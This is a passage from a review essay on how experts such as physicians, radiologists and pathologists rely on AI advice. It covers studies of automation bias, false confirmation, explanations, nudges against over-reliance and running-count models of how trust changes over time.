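Across all four groups, the recommendation did not influence 45 of the 72 decisions made with AI. Even the negotiators set it aside half the time. When they used it, they often changed the timing or the amount. One physician did not object to a small dose of vasopressor but would start with fluids and add the drug within a couple of hours if the patient didn't respond. Another, having agreed with the AI's recommendation to give fluids, was willing to use the amount it recommended. A third would have tried fluids but accepted vasopressors because the choice seemed like "a coin toss".

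The AI evaluated fluids and vasopressors as a combination, so taking part of its advice is not necessarily a safe compromise. A clinician who follows the advice on only one of them ends up with a different combination, which the AI may have rated worse than either the original advice or the clinician's own plan.

When clinicians saw the AI's recommendation, they chose the same treatment in about 42 per cent of decisions. Their choices matched it 33 per cent of the time when they did not see it, so most of the agreement was probably coincidence. The AI may have led some clinicians to depart from the usual treatment without adopting its recommendation. Half of the decisions made with AI differed from what most senior physicians had chosen without it, compared with 37 per cent of those made without AI. Only six of the 36 differing decisions made with AI fully matched its recommendation. The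 difference between the two groups was not statistically significant, and the comparison is slightly unfair because the researchers used the same unaided decisions to define the majority choice.

Explanations made the AI seem more useful to clinicians but did not make them follow it more. One version added a chart of the five measurements that had most influenced how the AI classified the patient. Clinicians rated this version 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale than the recommendation alone. They always saw the version with the chart after the one without it, so familiarity may have contributed to the higher rating.

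One physician rejected a recommendation because the chart did not show why a low level of urea in the blood would call for fluids rather than vasopressors. The chart showed why the AI had put the patient in a particular group, but not why it recommended a particular treatment for that group. A different chart, which compared five treatments, persuaded another clinician to give fluids instead of restarting vasopressors, partly because it showed that few clinicians had restarted them in similar cases.

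Clinicians might have interpreted the system's stranger advice differently if they had known more about the system. One recommendation was for 75 millilitres of fluid over four hours, which a physician compared to "sprinkling water on her". The dose was so small because the developers had divided past doses into levels containing similar numbers of cases, and patients had received little fluid in most four-hour periods. A clinician who knew this could have ignored the exact amount and still considered the advice to give fluid.

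Eleven clinicians said they would want to examine the patient next, for example by raising the legs or using ultrasound to test whether more fluid would help. This would let them check the advice against information the AI did not have. They could not do this in the simulation, so some may have ignored or modified advice that they would have checked at the bedside.

Eight clinicians expected the AI to follow the treatment guidelines, which recommend fluids before vasopressors. One said he was "rapidly losing faith" in the AI after it recommended vasopressors for a patient whose blood pressure he did not consider low. But some evidence suggests that giving vasopressors early can help, so the AI was not necessarily wrong when it departed from the guidelines.

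### Revising expectations

Experts who reject every surprising answer from a system can't learn from the correct ones. *Critical Engagement* (2025) argues that medical AI should let practitioners understand how it reaches its recommendations, because this helps them decide whether to keep or change their own judgements. *A Conceptual Framework for Establishing Trust in Real World Intelligent Systems* (Guckert, Gumpfer and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way for experts to compare their expectations with a system's results and revise those expectations where necessary.

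Their main example is a planner who organises parcel deliveries in a city. Vans bring parcels to small depots near the centre, and couriers take them the rest of the way on foot, by bicycle or in electric vehicles. An evolutionary algorithm searches for good plans by randomly changing and combining earlier ones. It divides emissions, distance, delivery time and number of couriers into 20 levels each, and keeps the cheapest plan it finds for each combination of levels. The planner can therefore choose from up to 160,000 (20⁴) plans.

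The planner writes down expectations as patterns that software can search for. For example, customer 2 should get deliveries by bicycle, customer 2 should come straight after customer 1, and depot 2 should be in use. The software gives each plan a score equal to the share of these patterns it contains, so a plan with two of the three scores 67 per cent. Guckert and colleagues expect the planner to trust a plan more if it contains the expected patterns and the algorithm also rates it highly. If the algorithm gives a poor rating to a plan with the expected patterns, they describe four possible outcomes:

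- The planner finds another plan in the collection that meets their requirements.
- The planner accepts the algorithm's solution and revises their expectations.
- The developers change how the algorithm measures quality, so that it fits the planner's expectations better.
- The planner rejects the solution and stops trusting the system.

Guckert and colleagues consider the first outcome the most desirable, although it avoids the disagreement without settling whether the expert or the system was right. Changing the algorithm makes sense if the planner knows something the algorithm leaves out, such as a road that is dangerous for cyclists, but it makes the system worse if the planner's expectation is only a habit.

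For the same reason, Guckert and colleagues warn against making the algorithm optimise for the score, because it might then choose plans that reflect the planner's prejudices over better ones. Suppose a plan sends a courier to customer 2 on foot and still meets the target for low emissions. An algorithm that rewarded familiar patterns might discard this plan, and the planner would never learn that the bicycle was unnecessary. They suggest also using the patterns to point out good plans that do not match them.

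Guckert and colleagues' second example is the electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Cardiologists already look for irregular gaps between heartbeats, which can indicate a rhythm disorder. The researchers wrote a database query that finds the tall spike in each beat and highlights gaps that differ from the average by more than one standard deviation. The cardiologist sees the highlights on the usual ECG trace and can check them by eye.

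Guckert and colleagues also used a neural network to detect heart muscle damage, such as scars, which even specialists find hard to see on an ECG. In one correct diagnosis, a heat map showed that the network had relied largely on parts of the heartbeat that doctors already associate with such damage. But the network had also responded to a change in the signal caused by the patient's breathing. A cardiologist might have missed this fault by looking only for familiar patterns, or mistaken the effect of breathing for a new sign of damage by assuming that every unfamiliar pattern was a discovery. The researchers therefore propose that experts treat a new pattern as a hypothesis and test it on further cases before adding it to the field's shared knowledge.

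The framework is a conceptual proposal, and Guckert and colleagues leave studies with experts to future work. The framework describes ways a disagreement can end but provides no evidence of how often experts revise their expectations or whether the scores would help them do so.

### When the system is better than the expert

*Whether to trust* (Frame, Coulthard and colleagues, 2024) argues that a model which outperforms experts must reason differently from them, because it has found relationships they did not know about. Experts therefore cannot have what Jacovi and colleagues call intrinsic trust in such a model. The paper concludes that experts can trust it only on outside grounds, such as an evaluation of its accuracy, and must take a "leap of faith" when it contradicts them.

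They are right that some of the answers must differ. Suppose a task has two possible answers, the expert is right in a share *a* of cases, the system in a share *b*, and they disagree in a share *d*. In each disagreement, exactly one of them is right. The cases where only the system is right must outnumber those where only the expert is right by *b − a*, so they must disagree in at least that share of cases. It also follows that:

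share of disagreements in which the system is right = 1/2 + (b − a) / 2d

In the earlier example, the expert is right in 80 per cent of cases and the system in 95 per cent. They disagree in 15 to 25 per cent of cases, depending on how many errors they share. The system is right in all of the disagreements if they disagree in 15 per cent of cases, and in 80 per cent of them if they disagree in 25 per cent. If the expert overrules the system every time, she remains 80 per cent accurate, as she would be without it.

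An expert should not always defer to the system. Suppose the system is 95 per cent accurate on every kind of case and its errors are independent of hers. On hard cases, where she is right 65 per cent of the time, the system is right in 91 per cent of their disagreements. On clear cases, where she is also right 95 per cent of the time, each is right in half of their disagreements. The three clinicians in the sepsis study followed the AI when they were unsure and overruled it when they were confident, which was sensible if their confidence was justified and the AI was accurate.

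A system can outperform an expert while reasoning the same way she does. A tired radiologist may overlook a nodule that she would have recognised earlier in the day, whereas a system that applied her own criteria consistently would mark it. She could then look again and see the nodule for herself. Experts need some other reason to trust the system when they cannot check its answer, as with a sepsis treatment whose effect on the patient nobody can know in advance.

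An expert cannot tell from a contradiction whether she or the system is more accurate, because a less accurate system must also contradict her. To use the formula, she needs to know both her own accuracy and the system's, which requires validation.

Frame and colleagues propose showing users which recommendations they would have to take on faith. They give the same data to a learned model and to a system of rules that experts have checked against their own reasoning. They then plot the recommendations on a grid, with the rules' priorities on one axis and the model's on the other. They expect users to trust the recommendations on which both agree, while experts examine the disagreements and update the rules if the model has found something new. However, the model and the rules could agree on a wrong recommendation if they share a mistake.

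A three-month pilot illustrated the idea with ten healthy adults aged 40 to 55 who wanted to sleep better. The participants were not domain experts. The rules ranked possible changes, such as drinking less coffee or getting more daylight, by how far each person was from recommended practice. The learned model ranked them by how much each factor contributed to its predictions of that person's sleep. Participants then chose which changes to make.

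The researchers measured relative trust in the model by dividing the average priority the model gave to a person's chosen changes by the average priority the rules gave them. One participant's choices averaged 2.5 from the model and 2.25 from the rules, a ratio of 1.1. Another's averaged 0.5 and 2, a ratio of 0.25. Only two of the ten participants had a ratio above 1, so most chose changes that the rules ranked higher than the model did.

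That does not necessarily mean they trusted the rules more. The researchers had told participants to choose changes they understood, could control and felt motivated to make, so someone might cut down on coffee because it was easy. The two scales were not equivalent either. On the one grid that Frame and colleagues show, nine possible changes had the lowest priority under the model but only one did under the rules, so even random choices could produce a ratio below 1. Participants who followed through on changes that the model ranked highly tended to gain more sleep (r² = 0.76), but with ten people and no control group, the pilot cannot show that the model's advice caused the improvement.

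## When trust leads experts to follow wrong advice

An expert who takes the leap of faith that Frame and colleagues describe will follow a system when it is wrong as well as when it is right. More trust reliably improves her decisions only if she can tell which of the system's answers to trust. To measure how well she does this, researchers can record her answer before and after she sees the advice and compare both with the correct answer.

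### Two scores for appropriate reliance

Suppose a radiologist decides whether each of 100 scans shows a nodule, and then sees a system's answer.

| Her first answer | System's advice | Scans | What she does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 70 | Keeps her answer |
| Wrong | Right | 16 | Switches in 8 |
| Right | Wrong | 8 | Holds firm in 6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 6 | Keeps her answer |

The correction rate is how often the expert switches after a wrong first answer when the advice is correct. Hers is 8 out of 16, or 50 per cent. The resistance rate is how often the expert keeps a right first answer when the advice is wrong. Hers is 6 out of 8, or 75 per cent. The advice corrects eight of her mistakes and causes two new ones, so she goes from 78 right answers to 84.

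Neither score means much alone, because an expert who always follows the system has a correction rate of 100 per cent and a resistance rate of zero, and one who never follows it has the reverse. An expert who switched at random in 40 per cent of disagreements would score 40 and 60. In all three cases the scores add up to 100, so a total above 100, such as the radiologist's 125, shows some ability to tell right advice from wrong.

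Both scores count only cases where the expert and the system disagree, so she can't judge the advice by whether it matches her own answer. If she accepted only answers she expected, the system would never mislead or correct her. Trust built up over earlier matches may make her more willing to switch but, as with Lu and Yin's lay participants, it doesn't help her recognize when she should. Her confidence in her own answer can help if she is more confident when she is right. Knowledge of the system can also help. For example, if she knows that it often mistakes bits of bone for nodules, she can keep her own answer in those cases.

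In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) counted helpful and harmful switches separately in an experiment with 200 lay participants. Each participant judged whether 12 cars were worth more or less than $15,000, with help from an AI model. Half also saw how the car's features had affected the model's answer. The researchers had altered some of the model's inputs so that it made fairly obvious mistakes.

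Explanations made the model seem more transparent. People who found it more transparent made fewer harmful switches, after the researchers accounted for their trust and sense of responsibility. But they also thought the model more competent and held it more responsible for the result, and both beliefs were associated with more harmful switches. The researchers found no comparable pattern for helpful switches. They measured these beliefs with a questionnaire after the task, so they can't be sure the beliefs caused the switches.

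The six scans that the radiologist and the system both get wrong don't count toward either score, because she already agrees with the advice and has no decision to switch. These six false confirmations make up more than a third of her 16 remaining errors, and an expert with perfect scores on both measures would still make them.

### False confirmation among pathologists

Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, tried to measure false confirmation among 28 pathology staff. Twenty-five were pathologists, two were pathologists in training and one had another role in pathology. Fifteen of the 28 had more than 15 years of experience.

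They had to estimate what percentage of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells. Pathologists do this before some molecular tests, which can miss a mutation if the sample contains too little tumour DNA. They usually estimate by eye because counting takes too long, and their estimates often differ widely.

Each participant judged 20 images alone and then, after a two-week break, judged the same images with an AI system's estimate. The system also showed an example of a cell it classified as tumour and one it classified as normal, and could mark every cell it had detected with a coloured dot. It was a real model, accurate on about half of the images and substantially wrong on others. For half of the images in each round, participants had a ten-second timer, and the image blurred after 7.5 seconds. They could still answer after the timer ran out.

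Rosbach and colleagues looked at cases in which a participant's first estimate, the AI's estimate and the participant's final estimate were all too high or all too low, and the final estimate was off by more than five percentage points. For each extra point between the first estimate and the AI's, the final estimate was 0.61 points further from the AI's. Participants' final estimates were therefore closest to the AI's wrong estimate when it was close to their first estimate.

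This would happen even without confirmation bias. A pathologist who always moves 39 per cent of the way towards the AI's estimate, however far away it is, will have 61 per cent of the distance left. Rosbach and colleagues recognised this problem and ran a second analysis to see whether participants gave the AI's estimate more weight when it was close to their own wrong estimate.

The researchers modelled each participant's final estimate as a weighted combination of the participant's first estimate and the AI's estimate. When the two were within 15 points of each other and wrong in the same direction, the AI's estimate had a weight of 0.60 and the participant's first estimate had a weight of 0.25. When they were further apart, the weights were 0.43 for the AI's estimate and 0.47 for the participant's. The researchers concluded that agreement had made the AI more influential.

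However, some of this difference could have arisen because the researchers kept only cases in which the final estimate was wrong. Suppose that 50 per cent of the cells are tumour cells, a pathologist first says 30 and the AI says 50. If she adopts the AI's estimate, her final answer is right and the case is excluded, but if she moves only to 35, the case is kept. The cases with a large gap therefore included too few in which participants had followed good advice. This could not happen in the cases with a small gap, because the researchers included those only if the AI was wrong.

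Participants were also more confident when the AI's estimate was close to their first estimate (3.87 on a five-point scale) than when it was not (3.24). False confirmation would produce this difference, but the images where the two estimates were close may also have seemed easier. A better test would have compared each participant's confidence with their confidence on the same image two weeks earlier.

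A second measure of reliance divided the distance between a participant's first and final estimates by that distance plus the distance between the final estimate and the AI's. It averaged 0.55 when the AI's estimate was close to the participant's first estimate and 0.49 when it was distant. Ordinary inconsistency can produce such a gap. Suppose a pathologist ignores the AI and changes her estimate from 40 to 50 just from looking at the image again. If the AI had said 45, her reliance score would be 10/(10 + 5), or 0.67. If it had said 70, her score would be 10/(10 + 20), or 0.33. A group that judged the images twice without AI would have shown how much estimates change from inconsistency alone.

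The researchers had expected time pressure to make confirmation bias worse. Instead, the slope, which was 0.61 overall, was 0.65 without the timer and 0.56 with it, while average reliance on the AI rose significantly, from 0.49 to 0.55. They suggest that hurried pathologists follow the AI whether or not it agrees with them. The lower slope partly reflects the higher reliance, since anyone who moves further towards the AI in every case ends up closer to it, which flattens the slope.

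The study therefore gives some evidence that an AI making the same mistake as a pathologist reinforces it, but it doesn't give a good estimate of how often this happens. Rosbach and colleagues also describe an earlier study by Rosenbacke, in which physicians used AI to assess the risk of repeated ear infections. When the AI confirmed a wrong diagnosis, almost no physicians changed it, and these cases made up two thirds of all errors. Many of those errors would have occurred without AI, because a doctor who hears no objection usually keeps her diagnosis. The AI does harm when its agreement stops her from catching the mistake by ordering a test or asking a colleague.

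### Wrong advice from image-reading systems

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over other evidence, including one's own judgement. Someone with this bias may accept a wrong suggestion, or overlook a problem because the system did not flag it.

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a much-cited experiment, showed how strong the effect can be among experts. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a rating that the radiologists believed an AI system had produced. The first ten of these ratings were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

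| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference to the radiologists' accuracy when the AI's suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but still less than half the time. The inexperienced radiologists were also more likely than the others to follow a suggestion that overstated how suspicious a breast looked.

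These percentages don't measure how often the radiologists resisted wrong advice, because every mammogram came with a suggestion and they may have made some of the same errors without one. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, warns against applying the figures directly to practice because the AI was simulated and wrong so often. The radiologists also had a reason to trust the AI, since its first ten suggestions were correct.

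AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a later pilot study in which Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham and colleagues had ten mammogram readers judge 60 cases alone, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. Of the cancers that the AI missed, the readers found a median of 71 per cent when working alone but only 39 per cent when using the AI.

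False alarms did not have this effect. Among healthy cases that the AI had wrongly marked, the share that readers correctly cleared rose from 21 to 39 per cent. The tool gave each mark a suspicion score out of 100, and one reason for the improvement may be that low scores reassured readers. On one healthy mammogram, six of the ten readers wrongly marked an area when working alone, but only two did so after seeing the AI's marks, which had scores of 10 to 35.

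Eye tracking suggests why a missing mark is harder to deal with. When the AI had missed a cancer, readers fixed their gaze slightly less often and for slightly shorter periods than they had without AI. The breast radiologists whom Lebovitz and colleagues observed easily ignored the tool when it failed to mark an area that already worried them, but readers who search less carefully may never find such an area. However, the test cases in the eye-tracking study contained far more cancers than ordinary screening does, and with only ten readers the size of the effect is uncertain.

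In another 2023 study, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a system with a known fault. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes the trial, in which 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read descriptions of patients with respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

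Each clinician judged two patients without AI, three with a reasonably accurate model and three with a deliberately biased one. One biased model, for example, gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians also saw heat maps showing which parts of the X-ray the model had used.

| | Change in accuracy without explanations | Change in accuracy with explanations |
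|---|---|---|
| Reasonably accurate model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

These changes are measured against the clinicians' accuracy without AI, which was 73 per cent. The explanations reduced the harm from the biased models by about two percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the explanations may have helped somewhat but were far from reliably restoring the clinicians' accuracy.

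When a biased model responded to age, the heat maps accurately highlighted low bone density instead of the lungs. To benefit from this, a clinician had to notice that the marked area was bone, realise that bone density indicates age, and conclude that the model was using age as a substitute for signs of disease. Jabbour said that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate. A one-sentence warning that the model overestimates pneumonia in patients over 80 would have spared them most of this reasoning, but the developers would have had to find the fault first.

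### Physicians given flawed language-model advice

Large language models give advice in fluent prose, usually with reasons. Since 2025, researchers have tested how physicians respond when that advice is wrong.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o if they wished. One group could see the original recommendations, while the other could see a set in which the researchers had inserted errors for three of the six cases. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70 per cent of the physicians in each group chose to consult ChatGPT.

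Reviewers who did not know which group each physician was in scored the diagnostic reasoning. Scores averaged 84.9 per cent with the original recommendations and 73.3 per cent with the altered ones, a difference of 14.0 points after statistical adjustment (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5 per cent of cases with the original recommendations and 76.1 per cent with the altered ones.

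The average includes the three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If they did equally well on those, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points in the cases that contained them. The trial shows that physicians can still be misled by bad advice after taking a course in AI. It can't show whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it. No group worked without AI, so the flawed advice may have been worse than no advice or only worse than good advice.

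Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, used a model's own mistakes rather than planted ones. They asked 101 US radiologists, with an average of 13.6 years' medical experience, to read 20 short case descriptions with scans and write a diagnosis for each. One group worked alone. The others received advice from GPT-4, which gave a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

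The next table shows how often the radiologists gave the same diagnosis as the model. For the list, it shows how often they gave the diagnosis the model put first. The ranges cover cases with correct explanations and cases with incorrect ones.

| Form of advice | Model's diagnosis was right | Model's diagnosis was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 81.2–90.1% | 25.0–30.6% |
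| List of five diagnoses | 75.0–87.7% | 63.3–80.0% |
| Diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 90.8–94.0% | 30.4% |

The list of five options misled the radiologists most. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the list looks complete when it isn't, so doctors stop looking for a sixth option. The list may also seem sound because it is a familiar way to present a difficult case.

Radiologists with step-by-step advice were the most accurate, 12.2 percentage points above those who worked alone and 7.2 above those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped the radiologists spot the model's errors. That is plausible in comparison with the list, but radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with hardly any explanation. The step-by-step advice was also more accurate to begin with, at 80 per cent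 against 75 per cent.

The step-by-step version still had an advantage in a regression that accounted for whether the advice was correct. The advantage was not significant in a comparison limited to cases where all three versions were right or all were wrong, though this left out the cases where the advice differed most. The radiologists also accepted correct diagnoses slightly more often when the step-by-step reasoning contained an error than when it did not (94.0 against 90.8 per cent), possibly because they were judging the diagnosis more than the reasons for it.

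The study did not record the radiologists' first answers, so the percentages in the table include radiologists who would have reached the same diagnosis alone. Some of the wrong matches could therefore be false confirmations. The language model alone was more accurate than any of the four groups, so the radiologists also lost accuracy by overruling it when it was right.

Both experiments used models that newer ones have since outperformed. Better models make fewer mistakes, but a physician who has seen fewer mistakes may be less prepared for the next one. Experiments with planted errors can show how physicians respond to bad advice, but they can't show how often physicians receive it.

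*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial that provides some evidence that physicians don't simply copy a language model's output in practice. Researchers compared notes by physicians whose patients had used a chatbot with notes by physicians whose patients had not. A classifier could not reliably tell the two sets apart, and they did not differ significantly in diagnoses, tests ordered or treatment plans. The comparison did not separate the chatbot's sound assessments from its faulty ones, so it doesn't show what physicians did when an assessment was wrong.

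### Attempts to reduce over-reliance

One proposed remedy is to make people answer before they see the AI's advice. This makes them think about the case and gives them an answer to compare with the system's. In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) tested this with 298 lay participants, who imagined working in a university support office. They predicted whether 15 students would graduate or drop out, with help from a simulated AI that was wrong about four of them. Some participants saw the AI's prediction at once, while others had to answer first and could then change their answer. About half of each group also saw an explanation.

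Answering first significantly increased over-reliance, multiplying the odds of accepting a wrong prediction by about 1.6. Spillner and colleagues suggest that participants who had already spent time on their own answer were more open to the AI's. False confirmation may also have contributed, because people who have committed to a wrong answer can then see the AI agree with it. The study counted these matches as over-reliance, along with harmful switches.

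The participants' stated trust gave little indication of this. It did not differ overall between the two setups, and it correlated at only 0.25 with how often people accepted the AI's predictions. Those who felt they knew the subject well reported more trust but did not rely on the AI significantly more or less.

Earlier research was more favourable to answering first. Spillner and colleagues cite a study by Buçinca and colleagues in which answering first reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, and another in which veterinary radiologists agreed with an AI system less often if they had answered first. The radiologists were experts judging cases in their own field, so their results are more relevant to clinics than those of people imagining an office job. But agreeing less often is an improvement only if the advice they rejected was wrong. Answering first may also make advice less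 helpful. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions improved doctors' accuracy if they arrived before the doctors had formed a first hypothesis, but barely improved it afterwards.

Developers can also tell users about a system's weaknesses. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tried this with 418 lay people in the UK and an AI system that distinguishes melanomas from ordinary moles. Everyone saw 15 predictions, each with a heat map and a score for how closely the image resembled the system's training data. Beforehand, one group saw no example predictions, and three others saw confident ones, unconfident ones or one of each. A fifth group saw one of each and also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the prediction.

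The researchers compared participants' trust ratings with several measures of the system's performance, such as its accuracy on the cases each person saw. Examples alone did not reliably change how well trust matched performance. Compared with no examples, the warning about limitations affected this match only for ratings of individual predictions, and only on some performance measures. For overall trust in the system, no difference remained after the researchers accounted for people's general tendency to trust AI and similar factors. Participants' trust also did not come to match performance more closely over the 15 cases.

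The warning may have been hard to use, because knowing that blurring can change a prediction doesn't tell someone which of 15 photographs the system has misjudged. The psychologists who tried PrISM had more practical information, because they could see when a patient's written comments contradicted the scores that the model relied on. Ventura and colleagues also asked only for ratings, not for decisions about the moles, so their results concern trust rather than reliance. Participants' ratings of their trust in a prediction, its trustworthiness and its accuracy were almost interchangeable.

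A remedy tested on physicians has had more success. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 physicians with AI training six written cases and optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Half of the physicians saw only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, an estimate of the recommendation's accuracy with a red, amber or green light. The estimate was the average of ratings from three language models from different families.

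Physicians who saw the additional information scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The light showed them where to look, so they did not have to understand how ChatGPT worked or find the error unaided. The trial cannot separate the effect of the light from the effect of the benchmark figure, but only the light differed from case to case, so only the light could help physicians tell sound recommendations from faulty ones.

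The benefit may be smaller for mistakes that ChatGPT makes on its own. The researchers had inserted the errors, so the other three models had no particular reason to share them. But models trained on much the same text may make the same mistake, and the light would then be green for a wrong diagnosis. A physician who had also made that mistake would see four language models agree with her.

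## How trust changes with first impressions and long use

If a physician and four language models, including ChatGPT, make the same wrong diagnosis and she never learns the true one, she will remember the case as one that ChatGPT got right. She may then trust ChatGPT slightly more with the next patient. Researchers have modelled this gradual build-up of trust as a running count.

### A running count of successes and failures

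The simplest version keeps two totals, *s* for successes and *f* for failures, and treats trust as the share of successes:

trust = s / (s + f)

The starting values of s (successes) and f (failures) represent what the expert believes before she sees any output. If she starts with s = f = 2, her trust is 0.5, as if she had already seen two successes and two failures. Without feedback, she has to count matches with her own answer as successes and clashes as failures. After ten matches and two clashes, s is 12, f is 4 and her trust is 0.75. If she counts each clash three times, f is 8 and her trust is 0.60.

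These numbers are an illustration, but published models take the same form. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, used one to predict the trust of 39 people who steered four simulated drones and checked their images for threats with help from an automated detector. Participants rated their trust in the detector after each of 100 trials. The researchers estimated each person's starting values and how much a success or a failure added to the totals. For most people, a failure added more than a success. The model's predictions, *s*/(*s* + *f*), had a typical error of 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for Lee and Moray's 1992 model.

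Under such a model, each new match or clash changes an expert's trust less as she gains experience with the system. Her first clash lowers her trust from 0.50 to 0.40, but after 90 matches and ten clashes, one more clash lowers it by less than 0.01. Her trust can also settle at the wrong level. If she counts each failure three times, her trust in a system that is right 90 per cent of the time will approach 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3), or 0.75, instead of 0.90.

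The model did not fit everyone. Some participants' trust swung up and down throughout, and four almost always reported very low trust, whatever the detector did. All participants learned the task in two short practice sessions, so the results are about beginners.

The starting values matter most in the first few cases. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss reasoning questions with a language model that argued for either the right or the wrong answer. Participants, who were students in the first experiment, relied heavily on the model from the start and became more cautious only after evidence of errors. In the count model, this corresponds to *s* starting well above *f*. Participants learned to tell a helpful model from an unhelpful one only when they saw the correct answers. Their own judgement could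 not have helped much, because students in a pilot study answered only 47 per cent of the two-choice questions correctly.

Both the ratio and the size of the starting values matter. An expert who starts with s = f = 2 and one who starts with s = f = 20 both have a trust of 0.5. After three clashes, the first expert's trust falls to 0.29 and the second's to 0.47.

### Early errors in an insect identification task

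Nourani, King and Ragan (2020), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, tested whether the timing of an AI system's errors affects users' trust. Participants saw 40 photographs of insects and other arthropods, each with a name that an AI system had supposedly given it. Of these names, 19 were correct and 21 were wrong. Half the participants saw all the correct names first, and the other half saw all the wrong ones first. All participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 after every five photographs.

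The analysis included 56 novices and 55 people with at least a year of university coursework in entomology, the study of insects. The trained group were students and practitioners, so not all of them were established experts.

Among the trained participants, those who saw the errors before the correct names reported significantly lower trust on average. Their trust started low and rose only slightly when the system began to get everything right. The others started with high trust and lowered it as the errors appeared. The order had no significant effect on novices, who trusted the system throughout and overestimated its accuracy, probably because they failed to recognise many of the errors.

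The next table shows what the count model predicts for someone who starts with s = f = 2 and recognises every error.

| Order | Trust after 5 photographs, equal weights | Trust after 40, equal weights | Trust after 5, errors count three times | Trust after 40, errors count three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct names first | 0.78 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.24 |
| Wrong names first | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.11 | 0.24 |

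The model can reproduce some of what the researchers observed. It predicts lower average trust when the errors come first, and if each error counts three times, it also predicts a large fall for one group and a small rise for the other. But it always predicts that both groups will end with the same trust, because they have seen the same number of successes and errors.

The trained participants' final estimates of accuracy contradict this. Those who saw the correct names first gave significantly higher estimates than those who saw the errors first. Although the system improved for the 27 who saw the errors first, only eight of them said their trust had risen. Eleven said they had never trusted the system, and five said their trust had fallen. One noticed the improvement but still distrusted the system because its early mistakes were "too scandalous".

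The evidence for a lasting effect of early errors on trust itself is less certain. In a longer trust questionnaire at the end, the effect of order narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055). The study also took only about 20 minutes, and few experts would keep using a system that began with 21 consecutive errors.

### What the count leaves out

To explain a lasting effect of early errors, the model needs a rule that depends on order. One such rule gives matches less weight when trust is already low, as if the person dismissed later successes as luck. If each match adds only a quarter of a point to *s* whenever trust is below 0.3, and the weights are otherwise equal, the participant who sees the errors first now finishes at 0.23, while the one who sees the correct names first still finishes at 0.48. Giving more weight to recent cases would not work, because the people who saw the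 errors first would then end up with more trust. Other rules could produce the same gap, such as giving extra weight to the first few cases, and the experiment cannot show which is right.

The count also gives every failure the same weight. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026), a study of people working with a robot, a severe failure reduced trust more when it followed a mild one. A model could give severe failures more weight, but it would also need to account for the kind of failure that came before.

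In *Trust in AI is dynamically updated based on users' expectations* (2025), online participants tried to detect deepfakes, which are fake media made with AI. Some saw an AI's advice while deciding, and others saw it only after making an initial evaluation. The advice improved detection, and its timing did not affect performance. Computational modelling indicated that participants' trust changed how willing they were to agree with the AI, based on how capable they expected it to be.

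An expert may come to trust a system because its answers match hers. If she then agrees with it because she trusts it, and counts that agreement as another success, her trust will keep growing without new evidence. She can prevent this by recording her own answer before she sees the system's and counting only matches with that first answer.

### Correcting a system's errors

Experts often have to correct a system's output, as when a radiation oncologist redraws an organ's outline. Many systems learn from these corrections. Making corrections might raise an expert's trust, because it gives them some control, or lower it, because it makes them spend time on the system's errors.

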